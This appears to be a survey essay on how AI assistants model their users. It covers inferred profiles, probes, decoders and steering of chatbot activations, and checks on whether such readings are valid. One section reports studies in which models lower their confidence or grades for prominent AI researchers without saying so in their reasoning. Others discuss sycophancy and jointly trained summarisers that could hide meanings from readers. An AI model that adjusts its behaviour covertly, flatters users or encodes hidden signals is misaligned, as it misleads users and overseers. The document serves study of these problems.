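In one of the paper's examples, GUM first records, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user sometimes looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It then records, also with a confidence of 6, that he sent a recipe to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement, with a confidence of 10, is that ice cream recipes regularly distract him. GUM's language model assigns all three confidence scores, whereas ROTE uses a formula to determine how much each new action changes the weights.

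Shaikh and colleagues checked these numbers with 18 people, who each gave GUM their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. The participants rated 76% of the statements accurate, including every statement with a confidence of 10. Simpler versions without retrieval or revision were about as accurate, but people preferred the full system's statements. Retrieval improved the confidence scores. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.17 with retrieval and 0.36 without.

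A system that gave every statement a confidence of 76% would have had a Brier score of about 0.18, so 0.17 is only slightly better. In a second study, GUM monitored five people's screens for five days. Its accuracy was 79% and its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 79%. In both studies, most of the error came from confidence scores that were too low. The scores may still help to rank statements, but an assistant should adjust them before treating them as probabilities.

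The difference matters when the assistant has to decide whether to interrupt. Gumbo, an assistant built on GUM, compares the expected value of making a suggestion with that of staying silent. It makes the suggestion when

*P* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*)

where *P* is the probability that the suggestion is useful, *B* is its benefit if it is, *F* is the cost of an unwanted interruption and *M* is the cost of failing to make a useful suggestion. Suppose explaining the beeps has a benefit of 6, and failing to explain them when needed costs 6. If an unwanted interruption costs 3, the assistant should speak when *P* is above 20%. If the rescuer is on a damaged staircase and the interruption costs 30, the threshold rises to 71%. An assistant that is 74% sure she doesn't know the signal would speak in both cases, but one that understated its confidence as 40% would stay silent on the staircase.

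GUM's accuracy depends heavily on the data it is given. It treated a phishing email as evidence of one participant's interests, so an outsider can change the model of a person by emailing them. Some participants said their email didn't represent their lives. Participants also flagged seven of 180 statements as violating their privacy. Users can edit or delete any statement, but they first have to notice that it is wrong.

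### From what people do to why they do it

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2026) try to infer the motives behind a person's actions, because an observation such as "uses a timer for work sessions" may be true without telling an assistant how to help. Their system starts with a list of things the person did. A language model groups observations that form a pattern or conflict with each other, then writes an "insight" about what might explain each group. One observation can support several insights. Taking on administrative work might suggest a habit of overcommitting if the person also volunteers for extra duties, but procrastination if they also leave urgent tasks unfinished. The system repeats the process on each day's insights to find motives that recur across days, and keeps links to the original observations.

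Nine people compared these insights about themselves with GUM's statements, giving 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The insights scored much higher on revealing something important about the person (an average of 1.17, compared with −0.37 for GUM). They scored somewhat lower on accuracy (1.30, compared with 1.72), but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

Another 12 people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. The agent's proposals scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs when it used the insights, and 3.84 when it had only the details of the task. Immediate usefulness scored 4.87 in both cases. This suggests that insights about motives can improve an assistant's proposals, though the comparison doesn't show whether GUM's plainer statements would have helped as much.

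The accuracy ratings are harder to interpret. Some participants said the insights described things about them that they had never put into words, but people can't easily confirm something about themselves that they didn't already know. People also tend to accept general descriptions of their character. A stricter test would be to mix in insights about other people and see whether participants rejected them.

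The system also overinterprets. It treated one participant's cooking with friends as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but did not think this was a problem. The system also drew conclusions about another participant's character from what she did during spring break. An assistant that made the same mistake with the rescuer might conclude that she avoids difficult victims, when it has only seen her pass two doors. "May not know the signal" is a more useful hypothesis because she can confirm or deny it at once, and her next few moves will test it.

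### Profiles of what someone values

The best measurements of how much information about a person a written description preserves come from studies of how people rate things. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings, such as which comments they found hateful, and write a short profile of the values that might explain them. A second language model, the decoder, then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers trained only the decoder.

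A description's usable information is the drop in the decoder's average loss when it receives the description. Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.80 with all the example ratings and 0.86 with the profile. The examples then provide 0.20 of usable information and the profile 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of the examples' information. On the four largest datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgements, the profiles kept more than 70%. In every dataset that included demographic details such as age and religion, except the political survey, the profiles were also more informative than those details. The 70% is a share of what the examples reveal, which may be only a small part of why people differ.

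Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the profiles influenced predictions in ways that made sense. They gave Google's Gemini model two profiles and two sets of predictions for the same question, and asked it to match them. For example, the question might be whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, with one profile stressing individual liberty and the other the common good. Gemini matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was easier because the researchers had chosen the pairs whose predictions differed most. The judge was also a language model, so the result does not show that people would understand the profiles equally well. Sorensen and colleagues list a study of whether people feel well represented by their profiles as future work.

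The profile is still a guess, because several sets of values could produce the same ratings. It may also miss what matters for prediction. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that a model not trained for the task could write summaries of a user that were vague or included irrelevant details. One summary recorded that a user liked short, factual answers, when the relevant fact was that the user preferred to talk about cats.

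A method called PLUS trains the model that writes a summary of the user together with the model that uses it. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a user would prefer from 59.9% to 69.4%. Written summaries also worked well on new subjects. After training on users who preferred cats or dogs, PLUS was 93.7% accurate for users who preferred birds or rabbits, compared with 44.8% for a method that stored each user as an embedding. With real users, the gain was small. PLUS was 62.9% accurate, compared with 59.8% for a model that treated everyone alike.

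If the two models are trained together, they could come to use a phrase to signal something other than its ordinary meaning, a risk similar to concept leakage. A person reading the summary would not know. Sorensen and colleagues left their profile writer untrained partly to keep the profiles understandable, which is safer when the person described is the one reading.

### Choosing between code and sentences

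A program always gives the same answer for the same situation, unless it includes random choices. A developer can test it on every recorded step, change one line and see exactly which predictions change. A developer can't test a plain sentence such as "Hurries when time is short" this way, because it doesn't specify how much time counts as short or how likely the rescuer is to pass the next door. A language model has to fill in those details through a process that is opaque even when the sentence is clear, and two models may fill them in differently.

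Plain sentences can describe things that nobody knows how to program. "Is worried about moving house" or "did not hear the second half of the briefing" could affect behaviour in many ways, and a language model can apply either description to situations its developer never anticipated. The person described can also read the sentences and dispute them, although a separate test is needed to show whether a correction changes what the system does.

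Code therefore suits routine behaviour with a limited set of actions, especially when the observer needs many fast predictions and a developer will check them. Sentences suit preferences, knowledge and circumstances, particularly when the person being modelled will read them. Sentences about what someone did or knows are safer than sentences about their character because they are easier to check.

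A rescue assistant could use both code and sentences. It could record that a rescuer "probably does not know what two beeps mean" as a sentence, with its evidence, and as a variable in the program that predicts her route. The rescuer could correct the sentence without reading code, and the developer could check how the program's predictions changed. The assistant should generate the sentence from the variable, because if a language model wrote them separately, the sentence shown to the rescuer could contradict the variable used to predict her route.

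## Reading the model of the user inside a chatbot

Chatbots form models of their users even though, unlike GUM, they weren't designed to. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, a language model may give the rate for the euro. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example of an inference that shapes an answer without appearing in it. The network holds the inference somewhere in its activations, with no dedicated place for the user's nationality. Researchers use the term "user model" for whatever these activations represent about the user.

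Choi and colleagues argue that training on human ratings makes chatbots more likely to form models of their users, because people give higher ratings to answers that suit them. A user model can help a chatbot give advice at the right level for the user. It can also lead the chatbot to agree with a user's mistaken belief, or to give a worse answer to someone who is unlikely to check it.

Small hints about a user can change what a chatbot recommends. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games. They then asked five open models for film recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White had no significant effect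 on any. The difference between a model's activations in the two conversations correlated with how much its recommendations changed (up to 0.87), though only weakly for hints that the user was an adult. Removing this difference while the model wrote its answer often countered the hints better than telling the model to ignore demographics.

This comparison shows that the hints mattered, but not what the model inferred from them. It also requires a matching conversation without the hints, which a real chat doesn't have. To learn what a chatbot has inferred about a particular user, someone has to read its activations or ask it.

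It is hard to tell whether a reading is correct. If a chatbot mistakes a man for a woman, the correct reading is "woman", so facts about the user can't show whether the reading is right. Each method needs some other evidence of what the chatbot has inferred, and many of the disagreements between methods come from the choice of evidence.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

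*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can push the activations along that direction and let the network continue from there, which is called steering.

Suppose a probe for a college education gives a total of −1.2, or a probability of 23%. If *w* has length 1, moving the activations three units along *w* raises the total to 1.8 and the probability to 86%. This shift always changes the probe's reading, but it changes the chatbot's answer only if the network uses that direction.

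Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied this method to Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced about 13,900 conversations. They then trained two probes for each attribute:

- The reading probe uses activations from after an added prompt that asks about the user. These probes were right in 94% to 98% of cases.
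- The control probe uses activations from the end of the user's own message, just before the chatbot answers. These probes were right in 91% to 96% of cases.

Steering succeeded 93% to 100% of the time with the control probes and 80% to 93% of the time with the reading probes. The reading probes were more accurate but worse for steering, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction controls the chatbot's answers. In one example, changing the chatbot's representation of the user changed what it said about flights to Hawaii. The team built the probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner and tested it with users.

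Their follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), extended the work to several open chatbots. The team steered the answers to 120 requests and found that the user model affected the answers in every chatbot tested. Steering an attribute had the same effects as stating it in the conversation. When the researchers gradually raised the socioeconomic status in the user model, the prices of the items a chatbot suggested rose too. They also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people. Without further training, the probes matched the writers' self-reported gender in 89.5% of cases.

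A probe can only assign the categories in its training data. The team began with three gender categories but dropped "non-binary" because the synthetic conversations, and the classifiers trained on them, confused it with sexual orientation. A dashboard built on these probes would therefore classify every user as male or female.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the words

A user who mentions grandchildren and a pension reveals their approximate age. A classifier could learn to predict age from the words alone, so a probe's success doesn't show that the chatbot made the inference. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested whether the text was enough by training a classifier on short sequences of words and letters from the 2024 study's conversations, without using a language model. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original probes.

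| Attribute | Words alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Garg calls the words-only score the floor. He measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe uses:

*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 100%, the gender reading probe covers about a quarter of the distance from floor to ceiling, and the education probe scores below the floor. These fractions are unreliable because the floor is so close to the ceiling, and every reading probe's score is within the floor's margin of error.

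The role-played users in the data were supposed to reveal the attribute, so almost any method could find it. Garg concludes that the accuracies don't show whether the chatbot has a user model.

The steering results are separate evidence, because changing the activations changed the answers. The Reddit result is also harder to explain by the words in the synthetic conversations, since real people wrote the comments. To rule that explanation out, a researcher would need to train a words-only classifier on the synthetic conversations and test it on the same comments. When Garg trained his classifier on conversations written by one language model and tested it on those written by another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Testing a classifier on text from a different source is more informative than testing it on new conversations from the same source.

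### Decoders that answer questions

A developer needs a separate probe for each attribute. *LatentQA* introduced a more flexible method, which trains a second language model, called a decoder, to answer ordinary-language questions about the first model's activations. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, adapted this method to read a chatbot's model of its user. Their decoder can answer questions such as what nationality the chatbot has inferred for the user.

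They labelled their training data by what they call revealed beliefs, meaning the facts about the user that a chatbot's answers take for granted. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the chatbot names an office in Tokyo, its answer assumes that the user lives in Japan. Another language model judges which assumption each answer makes. The researchers built the decoder in three steps:

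1. They wrote instructions to the chatbot that revealed one of 80 attributes of the user, such as exercising a few times a month. They paired each with a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as how many calories the user should eat.
2. They kept the pairs for which the chatbot's answer reflected the attribute, and did so more than it would have by default. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and 109,514 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.
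3. They trained a copy of the chatbot to answer questions about the attribute from the chatbot's activations. They used only activations from the user's question, so that the decoder couldn't simply read out the instruction.

The decoder could also answer questions about attributes it had not seen in training. The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had described themselves in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's actual gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the chatbot directly. The decoder agreed with the chatbot's revealed belief in 73% of cases and predicted those beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders.

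The difference between 61% and 73% matters because the decoder is itself a language model and could guess the user's gender from traces of the conversation in the activations. If it were only doing that, there would be no obvious reason for it to match the chatbot's assumptions more often than the facts. But the decoder and the chatbot are copies of the same model, so they may make the same mistakes independently. The decoder's closer agreement with the chatbot is therefore evidence, but not proof, that it reads the chatbot's model of the user.

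With the 70-billion-parameter chatbot, the decoder was right about gender in 47% of cases. Asking the chatbot directly gave the right answer in 26% of cases with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve. But 47% is a poor score for an attribute with two common values, so the decoder's lead mostly reflects how rarely the chatbot answered correctly when asked. For attributes other than gender, asking the smaller chatbot often worked well, and on one synthetic dataset it worked better than the decoder trained without those attributes.

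### Testing a decoder by changing the activations

Choi and colleagues also used the decoder for steering. They adjusted the chatbot's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, then checked whether the chatbot behaved accordingly. A decoder that read a single middle layer was good at reading but poor at steering. Its answer about the user's attribute changed much more than the chatbot's behaviour did. A decoder connected to every layer steered more reliably, but its answer still changed almost at once, while the chatbot's behaviour changed gradually.

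A stricter test used changes to the chatbot that were chosen without the decoder. The researchers found small groups of neurons that influenced which country the chatbot assumed the user was from, including a group of 14 for France. As they strengthened the France neurons, the chatbot became more likely to treat the user as French, and the decoder's answers tracked this change reasonably closely. The decoder needs this kind of check because it is as opaque as the chatbot it describes.

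*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) tries to make the decoder more readable. It passes the activations through a sparse set of concepts before they reach the decoder, so a reader can see which concepts were available for each answer. The decoder surfaced user attributes accurately and did better on the paper's tests than both direct questions and LatentQA. Its concept labels can be misleading, as can the names in a concept bottleneck.

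Revealed beliefs also have a weakness, because the question can create the assumption it is meant to reveal. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. For the PRISM conversations, they found only two prompts that worked well for gender with the smaller chatbot. They found none for the larger chatbot or for other attributes, so they judged those readings against the survey answers. A chatbot may not have one settled view of its user that every question would reveal.

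### A small vector that can be read and rewritten

*Belief Self-Distillation* (BSD) combines reading and steering in one method. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compress a chatbot's activations into a short list of numbers that should contain what the chatbot has inferred about the user. They first ask the chatbot multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes, including education, political orientation and trust in AI. They vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities the chatbot gives each answer.

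Two copies of the chatbot then take part in training. The first sees the conversation, and the second sees only a question about the user. A matrix *A* compresses the first copy's activations *h* into a user vector *v*, and a matrix *B* adds that vector to the second copy's activations *h*′:

*v* = *Ah*

*h*′ → *h*′ + *Bv*

Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, to make the second copy's probabilities match those the chatbot gave after the full conversation. The second copy is never given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user has to come through *v*. The vector has 128 numbers, 32 times fewer than the activations it summarises. Probes could still read the attributes from it almost as well as from the full activations.

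To steer the chatbot, Holmov and colleagues average the vectors for each of two groups, such as users it takes for men and users it takes for women. They then add the difference between the averages to the chatbot's activations. The table shows how often this changed Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice answer, compared with applying the same procedure to the full activations and with adding a random direction of the same size.

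| Direction used for steering | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| User vector | 78% |
| Full activations | 21% |
| Random | 13% |

The advantage over the full activations was smaller for the other two chatbots, at 23% for OLMo-3-7B and 13% for Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, even random directions changed 27% of answers.

Part of the advantage comes from how the researchers measured success. They trained *A* and *B*, but not the direction from the full activations, to influence answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, then tested steering with the same kind of question. The paper gives examples of changed stories and film recommendations, but the 78% doesn't measure how often ordinary answers change. Holmov and colleagues also found that what a chatbot infers about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

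Steering one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. If a user corrected the chatbot's inference about her education, its inference about her income might change too. This could happen because *B* writes imprecisely, or because the chatbot associates the two attributes, as many people do. A user who corrects one fact would want to know which other inferences had changed.

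### Stated facts, ordinary conversation and the default user

Many studies of user models put the relevant fact about the user into the conversation. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such conversations also work on natural ones. They added explicit cues about the user to ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. They scored the probes by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 on new examples with explicit cues but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the user vectors from BSD scored 0.70 and 0.67 respectively.

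Some of this drop may come from a change in the labels, which in the natural conversations were the chatbot's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. An explicit cue states a fact about the user, so a probe could learn to recognise the statement without learning how the chatbot represents a guess. The probes' success with Reddit users shows that training on synthetic conversations can carry over to real writing, at least for gender. But a probe trained on "I am a teacher" may not recognise a teacher who never mentions the job.

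Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the user vector is specific to the user. They describe the rest, which is the same for everyone, as the chatbot's default user. In all three chatbots, the default was a middle-income European man with no strong political views, although the probes read these attributes with low confidence. The researchers attribute this partly to the conversations they used for training.

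Choi and colleagues found that when their chatbots had no information about the user's country, they tended to default to the United States instead. Both teams studied Llama-3.1-8B, but one averaged its representations over many conversations while the other looked at what its answers implied about the user. A display that shows "European" or "American" may therefore reflect only a default, which depends on how the developer measured it. Showing how far the current conversation has moved the reading away from the default would be more informative.

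BSD covers only the attributes someone chose to ask about, and the researchers tested it at one layer of three chatbots of similar size. The user vectors are partly similar across chatbots. After rotating one chatbot's vectors to line up with another's, the researchers could transfer an inference about the user in 53% to 54% of cases where the two chatbots had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This is too unreliable for a developer to reuse one chatbot's reader on another without retraining.

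### Asking the chatbot what it assumes

The simplest method is to ask the chatbot what it assumes about the user. Suppose a rescuer messages her assistant, "Was I right to walk past that door?" She may want reassurance or to know whether she missed something. An assistant that assumes she wants reassurance could tell her she did well without explaining the beeps.

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) studies assumptions of this kind. Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers gave language models a user's message and asked for the three most likely descriptions of what the user was thinking or wanted. They also asked the models to score nine possible assumptions from 0 to 1, such as whether the user was looking for emotional support, information or validation, and whether the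 user was right.

For messages about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of them on average. For a more typical sample of chatbot conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

People agreed only moderately with these descriptions. When annotators chose between the descriptions a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, they picked the first more than 40% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. However, this tests whether the assumptions seem plausible to people, and a chatbot could act on an assumption that no person would make.

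To test whether the assumptions affect the models' answers, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Strengthening the assumption that a user wanted emotional support or validation generally produced more validating answers, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help produced fewer. Steering directly against sycophancy achieved similar reductions but lowered an automatic measure of answer quality by more than 50% in the worst case, compared with about 10% for steering the assumptions.

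When the researchers strengthened the models' assumption that the user wanted objectivity, the models unexpectedly hedged more. The direction labelled "objectivity" may have encoded a preference for neutral language, so a developer who relied on the label would have made the answers less useful. Steering the assumptions also did little to stop the models agreeing with factual errors, perhaps because a model that lacks the right answer can't give it, whatever it assumes about the user.

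Cheng and colleagues also found a possible reason for the mistaken assumptions. They showed participants statements worded to invite reassurance. When the statements were part of a conversation between people, participants thought the writer wanted emotional support or validation in 94% of cases. When they imagined putting the same statements to an AI system, they expected such support in only 58%. The language models still gave high scores for validation-seeking. The researchers argue that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for what users want from a machine.

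Asking a model for its assumptions can also change the behaviour they are meant to explain. When the models listed their assumptions before answering, their answers could become more sycophantic. A developer should therefore ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect what the user sees. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the stated assumptions are the model's internal beliefs. The probes may have picked up features of the language that only correlate with the assumptions, and a words-only classifier like Garg's would help measure how much they did so.

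### When a model adapts to the user without saying so

Outsiders who study closed models can't see the activations, so asking the chatbot is the only one of these methods they can use. Many closed models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning might show how they have taken the user into account. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether it does in *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026).

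They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can place the user's email address in the text the model sees. They tested 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities, and invented members of the general public. The tasks had nothing to do with who was asking. In one, Claude chose what it would do in an ethical dilemma, then rated its confidence that it would act that way. In others, it estimated its chance of solving a hard problem or graded another assistant's answer.

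With well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower than with the general public. Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average differences are small, but some individuals had much larger effects, including one prominent researcher with whom Claude's confidence in its choices fell by 5.0 points. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so Claude was responding partly to the person and partly to the organisation.

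The researchers then tested that prominent researcher's identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower with this user than with ordinary users in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. They chose this person because the effect on Claude was large, so the result may not be typical of other people. When they repeated the full study on another model, GLM-5.2, different people produced the largest shifts.

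The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the user. In the main experiment with Claude, an automated judge found that the reasoning mentioned the user in 118 of 14,066 cases, or 0.84%. Only summaries of Claude's reasoning were available, so the full reasoning may have contained more mentions. In the comparison across models, the older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in fewer than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The effects on behaviour remained even where mentions had become rare.

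A direct question can still show that a model recognises someone. When the researchers gave Claude a name and profession and asked what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people. But the answer doesn't show whether recognition changed a grade. The model may be unable to report that, because a fact can influence a system without the system having any record of it.

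*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a smaller study, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it reports. Probes could separate four age groups in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, and when the user's apparent age changed abruptly, the representation adjusted within one or two turns. But the model was poor at explicitly acknowledging the user's age.

For closed models, the better test is to send the same request from different users and compare the answers. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests with invented names may miss effects that depend on real people, so the comparison should include identities the model is likely to recognise. A developer with access to the activations can then look for those that account for the difference.

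The same approach would suit the rescue assistant, although most of this research concerns demographics rather than what a person knows. A developer could write pairs of conversations, one implying that the rescuer has learned what two beeps mean and the other implying that they haven't. In both, the rescuer would ask what to do at the next door. If the assistant explains the signal only to the rescuers who need it, its answers provide labels for training a probe or a decoder. The developer should test the result on real rescuers' messages and compare it with a words-only classifier. If the assistant explains the signal to everyone or to no one, its answers give no evidence that it has inferred what the rescuer knows, and there may be nothing yet for a probe to detect.

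## Checking that the readable model is the one the system uses

An assistant's display might show "does not know the signal" beside a rescuer's name. The label could be wrong because the assistant is acting on something else, or because the rescuer does know the signal. To check for the first error, a developer has to compare the label with what the assistant does, and alter the assistant's internals to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Checking for the second requires someone to look up the rescuer's briefing or ask her.

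### A warning from image classifiers

Early research on image classifiers showed that an irrelevant explanation can be convincing. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods of drawing these maps. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Another trained the network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the training pictures. A map that describes what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

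When the network's weights were made random, maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. The maps from these last two methods also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no trained network. People found them plausible because they outlined the object in the picture.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. With pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. So failing one such test doesn't rule out a method for every task. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network, not that the map is correct.

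A developer can use the same trick on a model of a person. If a tool still reports "does not know the signal" after someone has scrambled the assistant's weights, the report can't describe anything the assistant learned. A tool that survives this test should then go through five checks, in this order:

1. Does the reading predict behaviour on natural data that played no part in training?
2. When someone edits the readable part, does behaviour change as the label implies?
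3. Does a random edit of the same size change it less?
4. Do unrelated properties stay where they were?
5. Does the account still hold for new people and new tasks?

### Reading new data

If a probe on a chatbot's activations correctly classified users as experts or novices in 90 of 100 new chats, this would show that the activations contain information about the user's expertise. The user's own words also contain this information, so Garg compares probes with a classifier that is given only the text.

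One of Garg's comparisons is an example of a convincing result. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier given only the words was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a high probe score there meant little. But when Garg trained that classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, about the same as guessing. Probes trained and tested the same way scored 97%, so they must have used something beyond the wording.

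In the invented chatbot, the 90 correct readings match the person, so the ten errors are a better test of whether the probe shows what the chatbot assumes. If the chatbot explains basic terms to an expert whom the probe has misread as a novice, the reading matches the chatbot's assumption. If the chatbot doesn't explain them, the display would mislead anyone who relied on it to understand the chatbot.

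### Editing what the probe reads

A probe can read a property almost perfectly from a direction that the network doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small network that predicts the next symbol produced by a random process. The process moves among three hidden states, so a good predictor has to keep a probability for each. The researchers could calculate both the correct probabilities and the prediction that should follow from any edit.

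An ordinary least-squares probe, which minimises only reading error, recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, even on sequences it had not seen. But editing the activations along the probe's directions hardly changed the network's predictions. Another probe had about 11 times the squared error on unseen sequences, yet editing along its directions changed the predictions roughly as it should.

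The better probe differed only in having a penalty on large weights. For each independent direction in the activations, the fitted weight is

weight = *c* / (*v* + *p*)

where *c* is the direction's covariance with the property, *v* is its variance and *p* is the penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Another hardly varies (0.0001) but has a stray covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that hardly varies. With a penalty of 0.1 they become 0.24 and 0.01.

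Too large a penalty made the edits worse again, so Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one that gives the best edits. They did this with the language model Llama-2-7B, trying to make it assign one person the birth decade of another. Edits made with the chosen probe roughly halved the error, while edits made with the least-squares probe did no better than leaving the model alone. They chose the penalty using the same data on which they reported results, so a developer who copies the method should confirm the result on fresh conversations.

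A failed edit therefore has at least two explanations. The system may not use the property, or the probe may have found the wrong direction for it.

### The best direction to read and the best to edit

Even a well-fitted probe may point in the wrong direction for editing. Suppose one activation is on average one unit higher for novices than for experts, and a second has the same average for both groups. Within each group, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best probe points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second activation cancels most of the noise the two share. If the activations are normally distributed, a random novice scores above a random expert 95% of the time on this probe, compared with 76% using the first activation alone. But an edit along (1, −0.9) also lowers the second activation, which has nothing to do with being a novice.

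In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this effect in three language models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive, and for each built a series of directions, from the difference between averages to one that corrects heavily for shared noise. They compared edits along these directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each edit changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

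They scored reading by AUROC, the chance calculated in the novice example, where guessing scores 0.5. The best probes scored between 0.96 and 0.98. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for editing was closer to the difference between averages. The gap was widest for truthfulness, where editing along the best-reading direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of editing along that difference. A wider search over layers found the same pattern in 59 of 60 cases.

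In Gemma, the difference between averages barely separated true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.596), but editing along this direction shifted the model's preference for true answers about as much as the same kind of edit did in Qwen. A developer who kept only directions that separated true answers from false ones well would have discarded it. However, the effect shrank by about two thirds when the researchers changed the prompt slightly, mainly by removing an instruction.

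This supports giving a dashboard separate probes for reading and control, as TalkTuner does, and testing each one separately. The gap may be larger or smaller for user models, because neither concept in the study describes a user and the directions came from a formula instead of the usual probe training.

### Comparing with a random edit

In the invented chatbot, editing the expertise direction changes 25 of 100 answers, while a random edit of the same size changes 20. The difference is 5 answers, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 17 if the two sets of results are independent. Expertise is therefore readable in this chatbot, but there is little sign that the chatbot uses it. With 1,000 chats and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 9 per 100, which would indicate a real but small effect.

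Counting changed answers also doesn't show whether they changed in the right direction. Suppose an edit towards "novice" made 24 of the 25 answers simpler, while the random edit made ten simpler and ten more technical. The counts would be the same as before, but the evidence that the chatbot uses expertise would be much stronger.

Holmov and colleagues found, using random directions, that some models are easy to disturb. In a clearer case, Sadeghi and Becker edited their three models towards "unknown" so that they would admit when they couldn't answer a trivia question. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that turned into "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random edits with equal side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

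In addition to a random direction, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, use a probe trained on shuffled labels as a control. They edit along its direction with the same strength. This probe is fitted the same way as the real one, so any effect of the fitting procedure itself should show up there too.

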